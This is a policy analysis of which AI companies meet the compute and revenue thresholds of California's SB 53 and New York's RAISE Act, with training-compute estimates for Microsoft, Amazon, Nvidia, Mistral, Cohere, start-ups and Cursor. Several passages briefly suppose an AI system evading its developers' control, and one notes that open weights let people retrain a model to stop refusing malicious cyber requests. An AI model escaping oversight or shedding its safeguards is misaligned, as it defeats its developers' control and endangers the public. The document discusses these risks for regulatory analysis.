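Microsoft intends to train larger models. In the launch announcement, *Building a hill-climbing machine*, the head of Microsoft AI promised "a rapid scale-up in our compute and capabilities" over the following year (Suleyman, 2026). At the speed of the MAI-Base-1 run, 8,192 GB200s would take more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations, but 50,000 would take about 46 days. Microsoft can afford the larger cluster. But the announcement gives no size for any future model, so it doesn't establish that Microsoft has begun a run intended to exceed 10^26 operations.

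### What Microsoft says about coverage

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) names both RAISE and SB 53, the latter by its formal title. It promises an initial assessment of "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws" but doesn't say that any Microsoft model is in scope. Unlike xAI, which claimed to comply with SB 53, Microsoft has only promised to comply if the laws apply.

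Microsoft first published the framework voluntarily in February 2025, to keep a promise it had made at the Seoul summit. It revised the framework a year later in response to the new state laws and the EU's code of practice, according to the change log, which lists "aligning the scope" with regulation among the changes. The company now promises to publish material revisions within 30 days, the same deadline as in both laws. Employees can report concerns anonymously.

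Microsoft's framework sets four levels of risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work, but the company is still researching how to test models for loss of control and what level of that risk to accept. If Microsoft became a large frontier developer, its framework would have to explain its thresholds for loss of control too.

The documents released with MAI-Thinking-1 suggest that Microsoft did not regard it as a frontier model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* doesn't mention either law. It says the provider has not supplied information on "output formats" or "supported language", both of which a statutory transparency report must include. The technical report describes extensive attempts to provoke harmful answers, but it calls structured tests of dangerous capabilities "out of scope for this release". These omissions are lawful for a model at 7 percent of the compute threshold,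 though they would be serious for a covered model.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes AI governance across the company, including nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in a year. It is not a transparency report in the statutory sense.

Brookings names Microsoft among the companies that SB 53 covers, but the figures for MAI-Thinking-1 don't support this. The public evidence suggests that Microsoft was below the law's threshold with that model, but it may cross the threshold with a successor, or may already have begun to.

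### Amazon's Nova models

Amazon sells its own Nova models through Bedrock, a service of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that also offers other developers' models. It has disclosed some of the chip types it used for Nova but not the number of chip-hours, parameters or training tokens. Both methods of estimating compute require some of these figures.

The most recent usable figures are for an older model. In January 2024, James Hamilton, a senior Amazon engineer, described training a 200-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens, using 13,760 Nvidia A100 chips for 48 days.

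6 × (200 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24

That is about a twentieth of the threshold, but it is weak evidence of Amazon's position now. A company that kept pace with the fourfold to fivefold yearly growth in pre-training compute would multiply its largest run by about 20 in two years. At that rate, Amazon could have reached the threshold around the end of 2025. It is not known whether Amazon kept pace, and it might have kept the Nova models smaller to make them cheap to run.

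Amazon's data centres don't settle the question either. Its best-known AI cluster, Project Rainier, has hundreds of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, but Amazon built it for Anthropic. Counting those chips as evidence about Nova would attribute Anthropic's compute to Amazon.

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework is among the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025. It sets thresholds for three dangers: helping to spread chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, enabling offensive cyber operations, and automating AI research. Safeguards apply when tests show that "an Amazon frontier model" has crossed one of them. Nothing in the passages METR quotes ties that phrase to 10^26 operations, SB 53 or RAISE, though it resembles the statutory term. METR also found that the policy includes conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. Neither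 state requires developers to commit to either kind of condition.

If Amazon is covered, its safety framework may address too few risks. METR's summary of the framework doesn't include a model evading human control, which both laws treat as a possible cause of catastrophe. This is weak evidence that Amazon wrote the framework for a purpose other than complying with these laws. The timing supports this, since Amazon published it in February 2025, months before SB 53 had any safety provisions. Amazon doesn't appear to have publicly acknowledged since then that either law covers it.

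This makes Amazon the hardest of the three to classify, at least until New York publishes its register.

### Nvidia's Nemotron models

Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, but it also develops the Nemotron models. It releases their weights with unusually detailed technical reports, so the architecture method works well for them.

Nemotron-4 340B, from June 2024, is one of Nvidia's largest models by training compute. Nvidia reported that it trained the model on 9 trillion tokens. All 340 billion parameters count toward its training compute because the model isn't a mixture of experts.

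6 × (340 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^25

This is 18 percent of the threshold, more than twice the estimate for MAI-Base-1.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced a newer family, Nemotron 3. The largest model, Ultra, was to have about 500 billion parameters, with up to 50 billion active. Nvidia trained the smallest, Nano, on 25 trillion tokens. The estimate below assumes that it used the same amount of data for Ultra.

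6 × (50 × 10^9) × (25 × 10^12) = 7.5 × 10^24

Ultra has more parameters than Nemotron-4 340B but would have needed less than half as much compute, because few of its parameters are active at once. A model of that design would need about 333 trillion tokens to pass the threshold through pre-training, more than 13 times as many as Nano was trained on. The estimate for Ultra is provisional because it combines Ultra's announced size with Nano's token count. Ultra would pass the threshold only if that estimate were too low by a factor of 13, or if Nvidia also used far more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

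Nvidia made a third model, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, by shrinking and retraining Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta said took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Even if Nvidia had to count all of Meta's compute, it could have added 6.2 × 10^25 operations before reaching the threshold of 10^26, and the retraining used a small fraction of that allowance.

Like Amazon, Nvidia doesn't say that SB 53 covers it in the passages METR quotes from its policy, the Frontier AI Risk Assessment, and it doesn't appear to have said so elsewhere. According to METR, the policy lists cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination as possible risks of frontier models, and sorts models by their capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. It includes conditions for halting development but doesn't set a schedule for evaluations.

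The press report *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies* (Mousicos, 2025) was less careful, naming Nvidia alongside Anthropic as a company that the law requires to publish safety documents. Nvidia is a large Californian company with an AI business, but the law covers developers of frontier models. On the published figures for these models, Nvidia had not trained a frontier model, though it has the chips to do so at any time.

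### Hosting, supplying and investing

Microsoft and Amazon both offer other developers' frontier models to their cloud customers. Hosting these models doesn't make either company a frontier developer, because hosting a model isn't training it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine read New York's law the same way, saying that companies that only "use, deploy, license, host, or build applications" on others' models fall outside the definition.

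It is slightly less clear whether renting out chips for training makes a cloud company a developer, because its machines perform the operations. Both statutes refer to a person who has "used" computing power to train a model. The more natural reading is that Anthropic used AWS's chips to train Claude, since Anthropic chose the data and the design, decided when to stop and kept the result, though "used" could be read literally to cover AWS. The case for covering companies that sell chips is weaker still, because if supplying the hardware were enough, Nvidia would be the developer of a large share of the world's frontier models.

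A cloud company could also help a customer plan a training run. Its engineers often adapt software to the customer's model or repair failures during training, which is still a service to the developer. But if the two companies agreed on the model's design, shared the cost and both had rights in the result, New York could treat them as a group acting in concert, and California could argue that both had trained the model.

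Hosting another company's models may bring more obligations once the host has trained a frontier model of its own. The duty to publish a transparency report when deploying "a new Frontier Model", as Davis Wright Tremaine put it, isn't expressly limited to the developer's own models. Suppose Microsoft trains an MAI model above the compute threshold, then offers a new OpenAI model on Azure, its cloud service. On a literal reading, Microsoft would be a frontier developer deploying a new frontier model, and would need to publish its own transparency report for OpenAI's model.

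That is probably not what the legislatures meant. The report has to give the developer's website and a way to contact it, which makes most sense if the developer is the company that trained the model. The duty to report incidents also covers only the developer's own frontier models. Still, a cautious host could easily publish a short page with the basic facts and a link to the original developer's report. The risk summaries required of large developers would be harder to provide, since the host may not have run any assessment.

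Owning part of OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't count as training a model, however large the stake. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI's main business after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, but a non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the board. Microsoft therefore probably doesn't control OpenAI, so the two companies are probably not affiliates.

Even if Microsoft and OpenAI were affiliates, Microsoft would not become a frontier developer, because affiliation matters only to the revenue test. OpenAI already passes that test on its own, so nothing would change for either company. The same reasoning applies to Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

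### Jointly trained and customised models

Microsoft is already working on a model that would be hard to assign to one developer. Suleyman announced that the company and Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, would "co-create" a model for healthcare. Microsoft will contribute its AI technology, and Mayo will contribute its medical expertise and patient records with identifying details removed. Mayo will own the model and use it before other organisations get access through Microsoft's cloud.

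Nothing public suggests that the model will take more than 10^26 operations to train. If it were built on MAI-Base-1, the partners would need to add about 13 times the compute already in it to reach that threshold. If a later version did exceed the threshold, ownership would not decide who the developer was, because neither statute mentions ownership in its definition. If Microsoft's engineers ran the training on Microsoft's chips, Microsoft would have trained the model even though Mayo owned it.

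Whether Mayo counts as a frontier developer would depend on its role in the training. Supplying records and checking answers looks like contributing to someone else's training, while setting the model's objectives, approving the budget and deciding when to stop would look much more like training it jointly. Mayo's revenue is well above $500 million, so if it were a frontier developer, it would be a large frontier developer.

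Two other parts of the definitions could help the partners. A model built purely for clinical use might not be general enough to count as a foundation model, although the general model underneath it would be. Testing also doesn't count as deployment, so Microsoft could let Mayo try an unfinished version without publishing a transparency report. That exception would be hard to defend once Mayo's doctors began to rely on the model for ordinary care.

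Nvidia also worked with the French developer Mistral to build Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, in 2024. The model would have needed about 1,400 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold, so it doesn't matter which company the compute is attributed to. It would matter for a joint project at today's largest scale. The safest arrangement would be a contract that names one partner as the developer and gives it control of the training run. The contract would not bind a regulator, but it would be good evidence if the partners followed it.

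**Customised models** are easier to classify when each customer's version is separate. Microsoft's Frontier Tuning service lets businesses adapt MAI models to their own work through reinforcement learning. Suppose 1,000 customers each use 10^23 operations to adapt a model trained with 7 × 10^24. Together they use 10^26 operations, but each version's total is only 7.1 × 10^24, so none is a frontier model. The laws count compute per model, so a cloud company doesn't have to add up its customers' separate projects.

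If the cloud company did the tuning itself and fed the results of many projects back into one shared model, each round would be a modification by the developer and would count towards that model's compute total. But Suleyman says the customised models belong to the customers and are trained in the customers' own environments, which suggests that this isn't happening.

The hardest case among customised models would be one that Microsoft or Amazon adapted from another company's frontier model. Microsoft's framework requires an initial assessment when Microsoft fine-tunes its own or another company's model using more than a third of the base model's training compute. If Microsoft does not know the training compute of another company's model, the cutoff is a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

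This rule would not settle coverage in California or New York. If Microsoft used 2 × 10^24 operations to tune an OpenAI model that had taken 3 × 10^26 to train, it would be far below the one-third mark. The tuned model's training would still total more than 3 × 10^26 operations, with Microsoft responsible for less than 1 percent of them. Whether the rest would count toward Microsoft's total is unsettled, as it is for Airbnb and Qwen. If it did count, the framework's separate promise to assess any model that the laws cover would apply.

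### Apple, IBM and Salesforce

Other high-revenue companies also train models, but their published figures imply training compute far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Apple reported in 2024 that it had trained its main server model on 6.3 trillion tokens. It didn't disclose the parameter count, but the model would have needed about 2.6 trillion active parameters to reach the threshold. IBM's Granite 4.0 H-Small, from October 2025, has 9 billion active parameters and about 22 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 1 percent of the threshold. Salesforce trained its XGen-7B model on about 1.5 trillion tokens in 2023, which gives 6 × 10^22 operations. These figures don't rule out larger models that the companies have trained since or never described.

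## Mistral, Cohere and well-funded start-ups

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, was probably below the compute threshold in late 2026, but its revenue was near or above the $500 million revenue threshold. Cohere, its Canadian competitor, was probably below both thresholds. Several American start-ups have raised billions of dollars but have little revenue, so any of them could become a smaller frontier developer by starting one large training run.

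### Mistral's revenue and owners

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that annualised revenue was "north of $400 million", up from $20 million a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. That implies sales of about $33 million in January 2026. Revenue for 2025 was about $110 million if monthly sales grew at a constant rate over the preceding year, or about $195 million if they rose by the same amount each month. Even twelve months at the January 2026 level would have brought in only about $400 million. Mistral's 2025 revenue, which is what counts for 2026, was therefore almost certainly below the revenue threshold.

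Mistral's position in 2027 depends on its 2026 revenue, and sources give two slightly different targets for it. Mensch said at Davos in January that he was aiming for more than €1 billion in revenue in 2026, according to Journal de l'Économie's *Mistral AI vise le milliard d'euros de chiffre d'affaires en 2026* (2026). The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year* gives a target of $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. Mistral could meet the second target in December without having earned $1 billion during the year.

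Mistral's revenue for the year would probably still pass $500 million. Annualised revenue of $1 billion means monthly sales of about $83 million. If sales rose steadily from $33 million in January to that level in December, the year's total would be about $700 million. If they stayed flat until September and then rose in three equal steps, the total would be almost exactly $500 million. Mistral is therefore likely to meet the revenue test from 1 January 2027 if it came close to either target, but these were only goals set early in the year. Much of its revenue is in euros, and neither statute sets an exchange rate.

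No shareholder appears to control Mistral. Adnkronos' *Davide contro Golia* named ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, as the largest shareholder in February 2026. ASML had bought about 11 percent of the company in September 2025. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced another €3 billion in funding in September 2026, at a valuation of more than €21 billion including the new money, so the investors in that round together bought at most about 14 percent. Samsung Electronics and the Scaleup Europe Fund led the round, according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*.

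Stakes of this size don't suggest control, so the revenue of ASML and Samsung, each far above $500 million, probably doesn't count.

### The compute behind Mistral Large 4

Mistral released a public preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. Mistral described it as a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. On the architecture formula, pre-training would reach the threshold after about 340 trillion tokens:

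10^26 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14

A later model card from Mistral (2026) lists 52 billion active parameters, which lowers the number of training tokens needed to reach the threshold to about 320 trillion. Mistral says the training data covered more than 160 languages, but its announcement gives no token count, so the table shows a range.

| Pre-training tokens | Compute with 49 billion active | Compute with 52 billion active | Share of the threshold |
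|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 | About 5% |
| 30 trillion | 8.8 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 | About 9% |
| 50 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | About 15% |
| 100 trillion | 2.9 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | About 30% |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Microsoft used 33.55 trillion for MAI-Base-1. A corpus of 340 trillion tokens would be about ten times Microsoft's.

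These estimates cover pre-training only. They leave out reinforcement learning, the generation of any synthetic data, calculations repeated to save memory and the extra computation needed for long texts. They also leave out the 1.6-billion-parameter component that processes images, which would add only about 3 percent even if every token passed through it. Reinforcement learning is the most important omission. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Mistral built a system that can generate hundreds of thousands of isolated practice environments for the model, and credits much of the model's performance to reinforcement learning.

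The hardware method includes everything Mistral ran on its training chips, so it is a useful check. Mistral says it used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which press reports round to 4,000. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training took roughly two months. Using the chip speed from the Microsoft calculation and 35 percent utilisation:

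3,800 × (60 × 86,400) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.35 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

That is 17 percent of the threshold, and enough to pre-train the model on almost 60 trillion tokens if Mistral used none of it for reinforcement learning. At the 20 percent utilisation Microsoft achieved, the total falls to about 10^25 operations.

The utilisation figure is a guess, but it can't change the result. Even if every chip had run at its full 8-bit speed for all 60 days, which no real training run comes close to, the total would have been 9.8 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold.

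The estimate could be too low if the two months left out a long stretch of training. Mistral was still applying reinforcement learning when it released the preview, and later reported three more weeks of it before publishing the weights. Three weeks on the same chips at 35 percent utilisation would add about 6 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to roughly 2.3 × 10^25. Mistral would have needed to train on the whole cluster for about 348 days to reach 10^26. Its previous flagship, Mistral Large 3, is even less likely to have exceeded that threshold. Mistral trained it on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, which would have needed about three years to reach 10^26 operations.

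Large 4 is therefore very probably not a frontier model. If it were, Mistral would have had to publish a transparency report when it opened the preview to the public on 6 October, rather than when it released the weights later that month. Before releasing the weights, Mistral also gave cybersecurity companies and state authorities a version with fewer restrictions for testing, but that probably wouldn't count as deployment. The three weeks of extra training raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), so the open-weight version might have counted as substantially modified and needed its own report.

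### Mistral's next training run

Mistral has more chips than it used for Large 4, and more are on the way. CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* describes a site near Paris that will hold 13,800 chips. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* gives a figure of 18,000 chips for the company's computing platform in Essonne, also near Paris. The two figures may overlap. Mistral aims for one gigawatt of capacity across the EU by 2030, enough for roughly 300,000 chips if each used as much electricity as those at the 13,800-chip site.

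| Chips training one model full-time | Days to reach 10^26 at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|
| 3,800 (Large 4) | 348 |
| 13,800 | 96 |
| 18,000 | 74 |
| 300,000 (one gigawatt) | About 4 |

These times are optimistic because, according to The Decoder, Mistral rents computing to customers and trains new models on the same chips at night. If Mistral used 13,800 chips for training half the time, training would take more than six months. Mistral has also had to wait for chips. Guillaume Lample, its chief scientist, told Journal du Net in October that those bought with money from the September 2025 funding round would arrive only in the following weeks.

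Mistral plans a major update to Large 4 by about early December 2026 and intends to use it as the base for later models. If the update continues training the existing model, its compute will add to Large 4's. Starting from 2.3 × 10^25 operations, Mistral would need another 7.7 × 10^25 to reach the 10^26 threshold, or about 74 days on 13,800 chips. The update is therefore unlikely to pass the threshold by December, but a successor built on it could in 2027. Lample also told Franzen that Mistral would build larger models, but did not say how large.

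Mistral might skip the lower tier. If its 2026 revenue exceeded $500 million and it began a qualifying training run in March 2027, it would be a large frontier developer from the first day, provided that the laws apply to a company in France. If it began the run in December 2026 instead, it would be a smaller frontier developer for a few weeks at most.

### Cohere

Cohere, based in Toronto, sells language models mainly to businesses and governments. Command A, released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters, more than any earlier Command model. It uses all of them for every token, unlike a mixture-of-experts model. Cohere didn't publish the number of training tokens, but the model would have needed about 150 trillion to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Training on 30 trillion would have taken 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 percent of the threshold.

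Many of Cohere's customers want to keep models on their own equipment, so the company designed Command A to run on two chips and has a commercial reason to keep its models fairly small. A small model could still cross the threshold if Cohere trained it on an enormous amount of data or applied far more reinforcement learning, but neither seems likely for Command A. The figures are less informative about models that Cohere has released since.

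Press reports put Cohere's annualised revenue at about $240 million at the end of 2025. Its revenue for the calendar year was probably lower because sales were growing. It would therefore have been only in the lower tier in 2026 if it had trained a frontier model. To reach the upper tier in 2027, it would have needed to more than double its sales in a year.

A change of ownership could put Cohere over the revenue threshold sooner. In April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, announced a plan to combine, with a large investment from Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl. Aleph Alpha's revenue is too small to make much difference, but Schwarz has annual sales of more than €150 billion, which would put Cohere over the threshold if Schwarz gained control.

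Cohere published its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework in February 2025, five months before SB 53 had any safety provisions, so that version contains no claim that the law covers Cohere. The word "frontier" in the title isn't evidence of coverage, because Cohere had promised such a policy at the Seoul summit.

### Start-ups with more funding than revenue

The hardware for a training run at the threshold now costs roughly $30 million to $65 million, according to the earlier estimate. A company that has raised $2 billion can afford that many times over, so its funding is weak evidence of whether it has begun such a run. Its chips, published models and stated plans are better evidence.

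**Safe Superintelligence** is the hardest to assess. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two partners in 2024, and it had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025. The founders said at the launch that they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. Sutskever argued in a 2025 interview that the company had more compute for research than its funding suggested, because larger rivals use much of their compute to serve customers. But research compute can go into many small experiments, so his remark doesn't show that the company has begun a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations.

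**Thinking Machines Lab**, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models, including some from Meta and Alibaba, on the company's chips, which is not evidence that it has trained a large model of its own. In March 2026 the company announced an agreement with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of computing systems, the first due in early 2027. A tenth of that capacity could reach the computing threshold in about six weeks, so the company may well become a frontier developer soon after the chips arrive.

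**Reflection AI** raised $2 billion in October 2025 and said it would train an open-weight model on tens of trillions of tokens. It announced that model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. If trained on 30 trillion tokens, Beam would need about 560 billion active parameters to reach the threshold. The large open-weight models compared in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* have at most 104 billion, so Beam is probably well below the threshold. Beam also scored 44 percent on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, against 62 percent for the preview of Large 4, according to figures Mistral gave Franzen. The lower score is only weak evidence that Beam used less compute, since a company can use compute inefficiently.

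**Magic** builds coding models that can read very large programs at once. In 2024 it announced a training cluster at Google Cloud with 8,000 H100s, which would take about 413 days to reach 10^26 operations at 35 percent utilisation. Magic also planned a second cluster with tens of thousands of newer chips, which could reach that total in weeks. It is unknown whether Magic has used those chips for one long run, but it had raised only about $465 million by 2024, much less than the others.

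**Arcee AI** made a serious training effort that still fell far below the threshold. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and said it had trained the model on 17 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 operations, about 1.3 percent of the threshold. Training took about a month on 2,048 recent Nvidia chips.

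### When a start-up never releases its model

Suppose Safe Superintelligence begins a training run on 1 March 2027 and plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations. It becomes a frontier developer that day, and it counts as a smaller one because it has no revenue. It finishes the model in August and uses it only for its own research.

From March the company must protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it hasn't deployed, so it has to tell either state that the model exists only if a critical safety incident occurs. Even then, it would face no civil penalty for failing to report the incident.

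A large frontier developer in the same position would also have to provide a framework and regular summaries of its internal-use assessments. A laboratory with no products would use its models only internally for years. Those duties address that situation, but they don't apply to a laboratory with no revenue.

The company would become large on 1 January 2029 if it licensed the model for $600 million in 2028, or sooner if a company with high revenue took control of it.

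It is less clear whether interest on cash counts as revenue. Companies outside finance usually report it separately, but "gross revenues" could be read to include it. At 4 percent, $3 billion would earn $120 million a year. Interest alone would exceed the $500 million threshold only for a lab with more than about $12.5 billion in cash, but it could also push a lab with substantial sales over the threshold.

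### Likely status of each company

The table gives each company's probable position at the end of November 2026. The confidence level refers to whether the company has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

| Company | Likely status | Confidence | Fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Not a frontier developer | Fairly high | It has begun a run planned to pass 10^26 operations |
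| Cohere | Not a frontier developer | Moderate | A newer model took at least five times the compute estimated for Command A |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown; smaller if covered | Low | Its budget for its largest run |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Probably not yet a frontier developer; smaller if covered | Low | It has begun a large run of its own |
| Reflection AI | Probably not a frontier developer; smaller if covered | Moderate | Beam's training total, including reinforcement learning, exceeds 10^26 |
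| Magic | Probably not a frontier developer; smaller if covered | Moderate | It has used its larger cluster for one long run |
| Arcee AI | Not a frontier developer | High | It has begun a run about 75 times larger than Trinity Large |

The revenue tiers of the last five companies are more certain than their training compute. None is known to have had revenue near $500 million in 2025, and none has an obvious controlling owner that did.

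### Is the lighter tier sound for these companies?

The best argument for using revenue is that a company that sells little usually has few customers, so fewer people can misuse its products. Companies that find customers can also outgrow the lighter tier quickly. Mistral's annualised revenue rose twentyfold in a year, and at that rate a start-up with $25 million in revenue would reach $500 million in a year. On this view, the lighter tier is a short grace period for companies that have not yet had time to hire compliance staff.

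That argument is weak for open-weight models, which can spread widely without earning their developer anything. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president for science, told Journal du Net that cutting off access to a model is much harder once copies of its weights are all over the internet. He meant this as an advantage for customers, who can't lose a model they have downloaded. But the developer also can't withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous use for it.

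Revenue is also a poor guide to the risks of a model that stays inside the company. A system that evades its developers' control could be dangerous before the company has any customers. Such a company must still report serious incidents, but only after they happen.

Large 4 is a good test of whether a developer with low revenue also has less capable models. Mistral had less than $500 million in revenue the year before it released the model, yet Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 82 percent on a test of reproducing and then patching a real software vulnerability, higher than any other model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored near zero because they refused the task, so the scores partly reflect refusals. On another test in the same index, where GPT-6 Astra refused less often, it scored 37 percent and Large 4 scored 16 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. At least five Chinese open-weight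 models also did better than Large 4 on a broad index of general ability.

Large 4 doesn't match the leading models overall, but it comes close enough in cybersecurity to show that a company with modest revenue can build a model that is useful to defenders and attractive to attackers. Mistral says the released version refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, but anyone with the weights can try to train the model to stop refusing.

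Even removing the revenue threshold would not bring Large 4 under either law, because the model used perhaps a fifth of the threshold compute. A legislature mainly worried about models like this one would have to lower the compute threshold or test for capability, and either change would cover many more companies.

Cost is a weak reason to give lighter duties to a developer that passes 10^26 operations and has billions of dollars. Writing a framework and testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs little compared with the chips, though it takes skilled staff, and a team of thirty would feel the loss if three researchers moved to this work. The burden is more serious for companies that will reach the threshold later, as hardware gets cheaper, and that have only a few tens of millions of dollars and no large investors.

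A legislature could protect those companies without exempting the rich laboratories. It could require summaries of internal-use risks from any frontier developer that had raised more than, say, $1 billion, and keep the upper tier's other duties tied to revenue. It could also set a modest penalty for failing to file the incident reports that every frontier developer already owes. That penalty would cover a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence even if it never sold anything.

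## Building on, distilling from or staying smaller than a frontier model

A company can offer a strong model without using more than 10^26 operations itself. It can start from a model someone else trained, train a small model on a large one's outputs, or get more ability out of each operation. All three are ordinary engineering practices that predate both laws.

### Modifying another company's model

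Both statutes apply one compute test to the model and another to the person who trains it. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a frontier model's compute is the total used for "the original training run" and any later changes that "the developer applies" to an existing model. The definition of a frontier developer covers a person who trains such a model, but only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to exceed the threshold. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act has the same two clauses.

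On a narrow reading, a company that modifies someone else's open-weight model counts only the operations it used itself, while on a broad reading it also counts those used to train the model it started from. The two totals are equal when one company does all the training.

| Training | Model's total | Frontier developer, narrow reading | Frontier developer, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A uses 9 × 10^25, then adds 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | A | A |
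| A uses 9 × 10^25, and company B adds 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Nobody | B |
| A uses 9 × 10^25, and B adds 1.1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | B | B |
| A uses 3 × 10^26, and B adds 10^20 | Just over 3 × 10^26 | A | A and B |

The second row is the difficult one. The finished model is the same as in the first row, but on the narrow reading it is a frontier model with no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report for it or report incidents involving it.

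The broad reading has some support in the text. To count as a frontier developer, a company must use enough compute to meet "the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, which include the rule that adds later training to the original run. That rule doesn't require the same company to have done both, and the words "the developer applies" limit only the modifications. There is also a safety argument, since a company that retrains a powerful model can remove its safeguards or give it new abilities. The original developer has to report incidents only for its own frontier models, which may not include a copy modified by someone else.

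The narrow reading is still better, because "the person" is the subject of "has used", and a start-up that downloads a model's weights has not used the operations that produced them. The broad reading would also have consequences that a legislature is unlikely to have wanted. For example, a student who briefly fine-tuned the open-weight model in the last row would become a frontier developer and have to publish a transparency report before sharing the result.

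Other parts of SB 53 support the same reading. The legislature found that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed", which suggests it knew the act did not cover some of them. It also told the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that a company can apply before it starts training. A company that modifies someone else's model often can't find out how much compute the original developer used, and without that figure it could not apply the broad reading.

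The clause about what the person "has used" would have a purpose under either reading, because it also covers companies that intend to cross the threshold but haven't yet. This weakens one argument for the narrow reading, which is that the words "has used" would be redundant under the broad one.

Legal commentary leans towards the narrow reading without arguing for it. Davis Wright Tremaine advises a company that uses frontier models to check whether "its current training" exceeds or will exceed 10^26 operations. The *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, notes that the total is cumulative but treats this as part of the definition of a model and doesn't discuss a second company. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

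If the narrow reading is right, Airbnb would not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen, nor would Microsoft by lightly tuning an OpenAI model. A company that starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could add 6.2 × 10^25 operations of its own before reaching the threshold on the broad reading, and 10^26 on the narrow one. A legislature that disliked both results could count the original training only when the added training is substantial, much as Microsoft's framework does with its one-third test.

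### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, the coding company that SpaceX bought in August, is the best real example. It built two successful models on a Chinese company's open weights before it began training one from scratch.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor continued pre-training the model on a large dataset of mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning on software tasks, which the model attempted in copies of Cursor's working environment. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the next version, released in May 2026, started from the same Kimi model.

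Cursor has said how the compute divides between the two companies, but not the total. Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85 percent, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

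A rough total follows from these shares and an estimate for the base. Kimi K2, the model before K2.5, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026), a trade blog:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24

*Cursor Composer 2.5 Review* (2026), from another trade blog, Build Fast with AI, attributes 7.5 percent of Composer 2.5's compute to K2 and another 7.5 percent to the further training that produced K2.5. If that is right, training the K2.5 base took about 6 × 10^24 operations in total.

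| Model | Base's share | Cursor's own compute | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | About 25% | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 3.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

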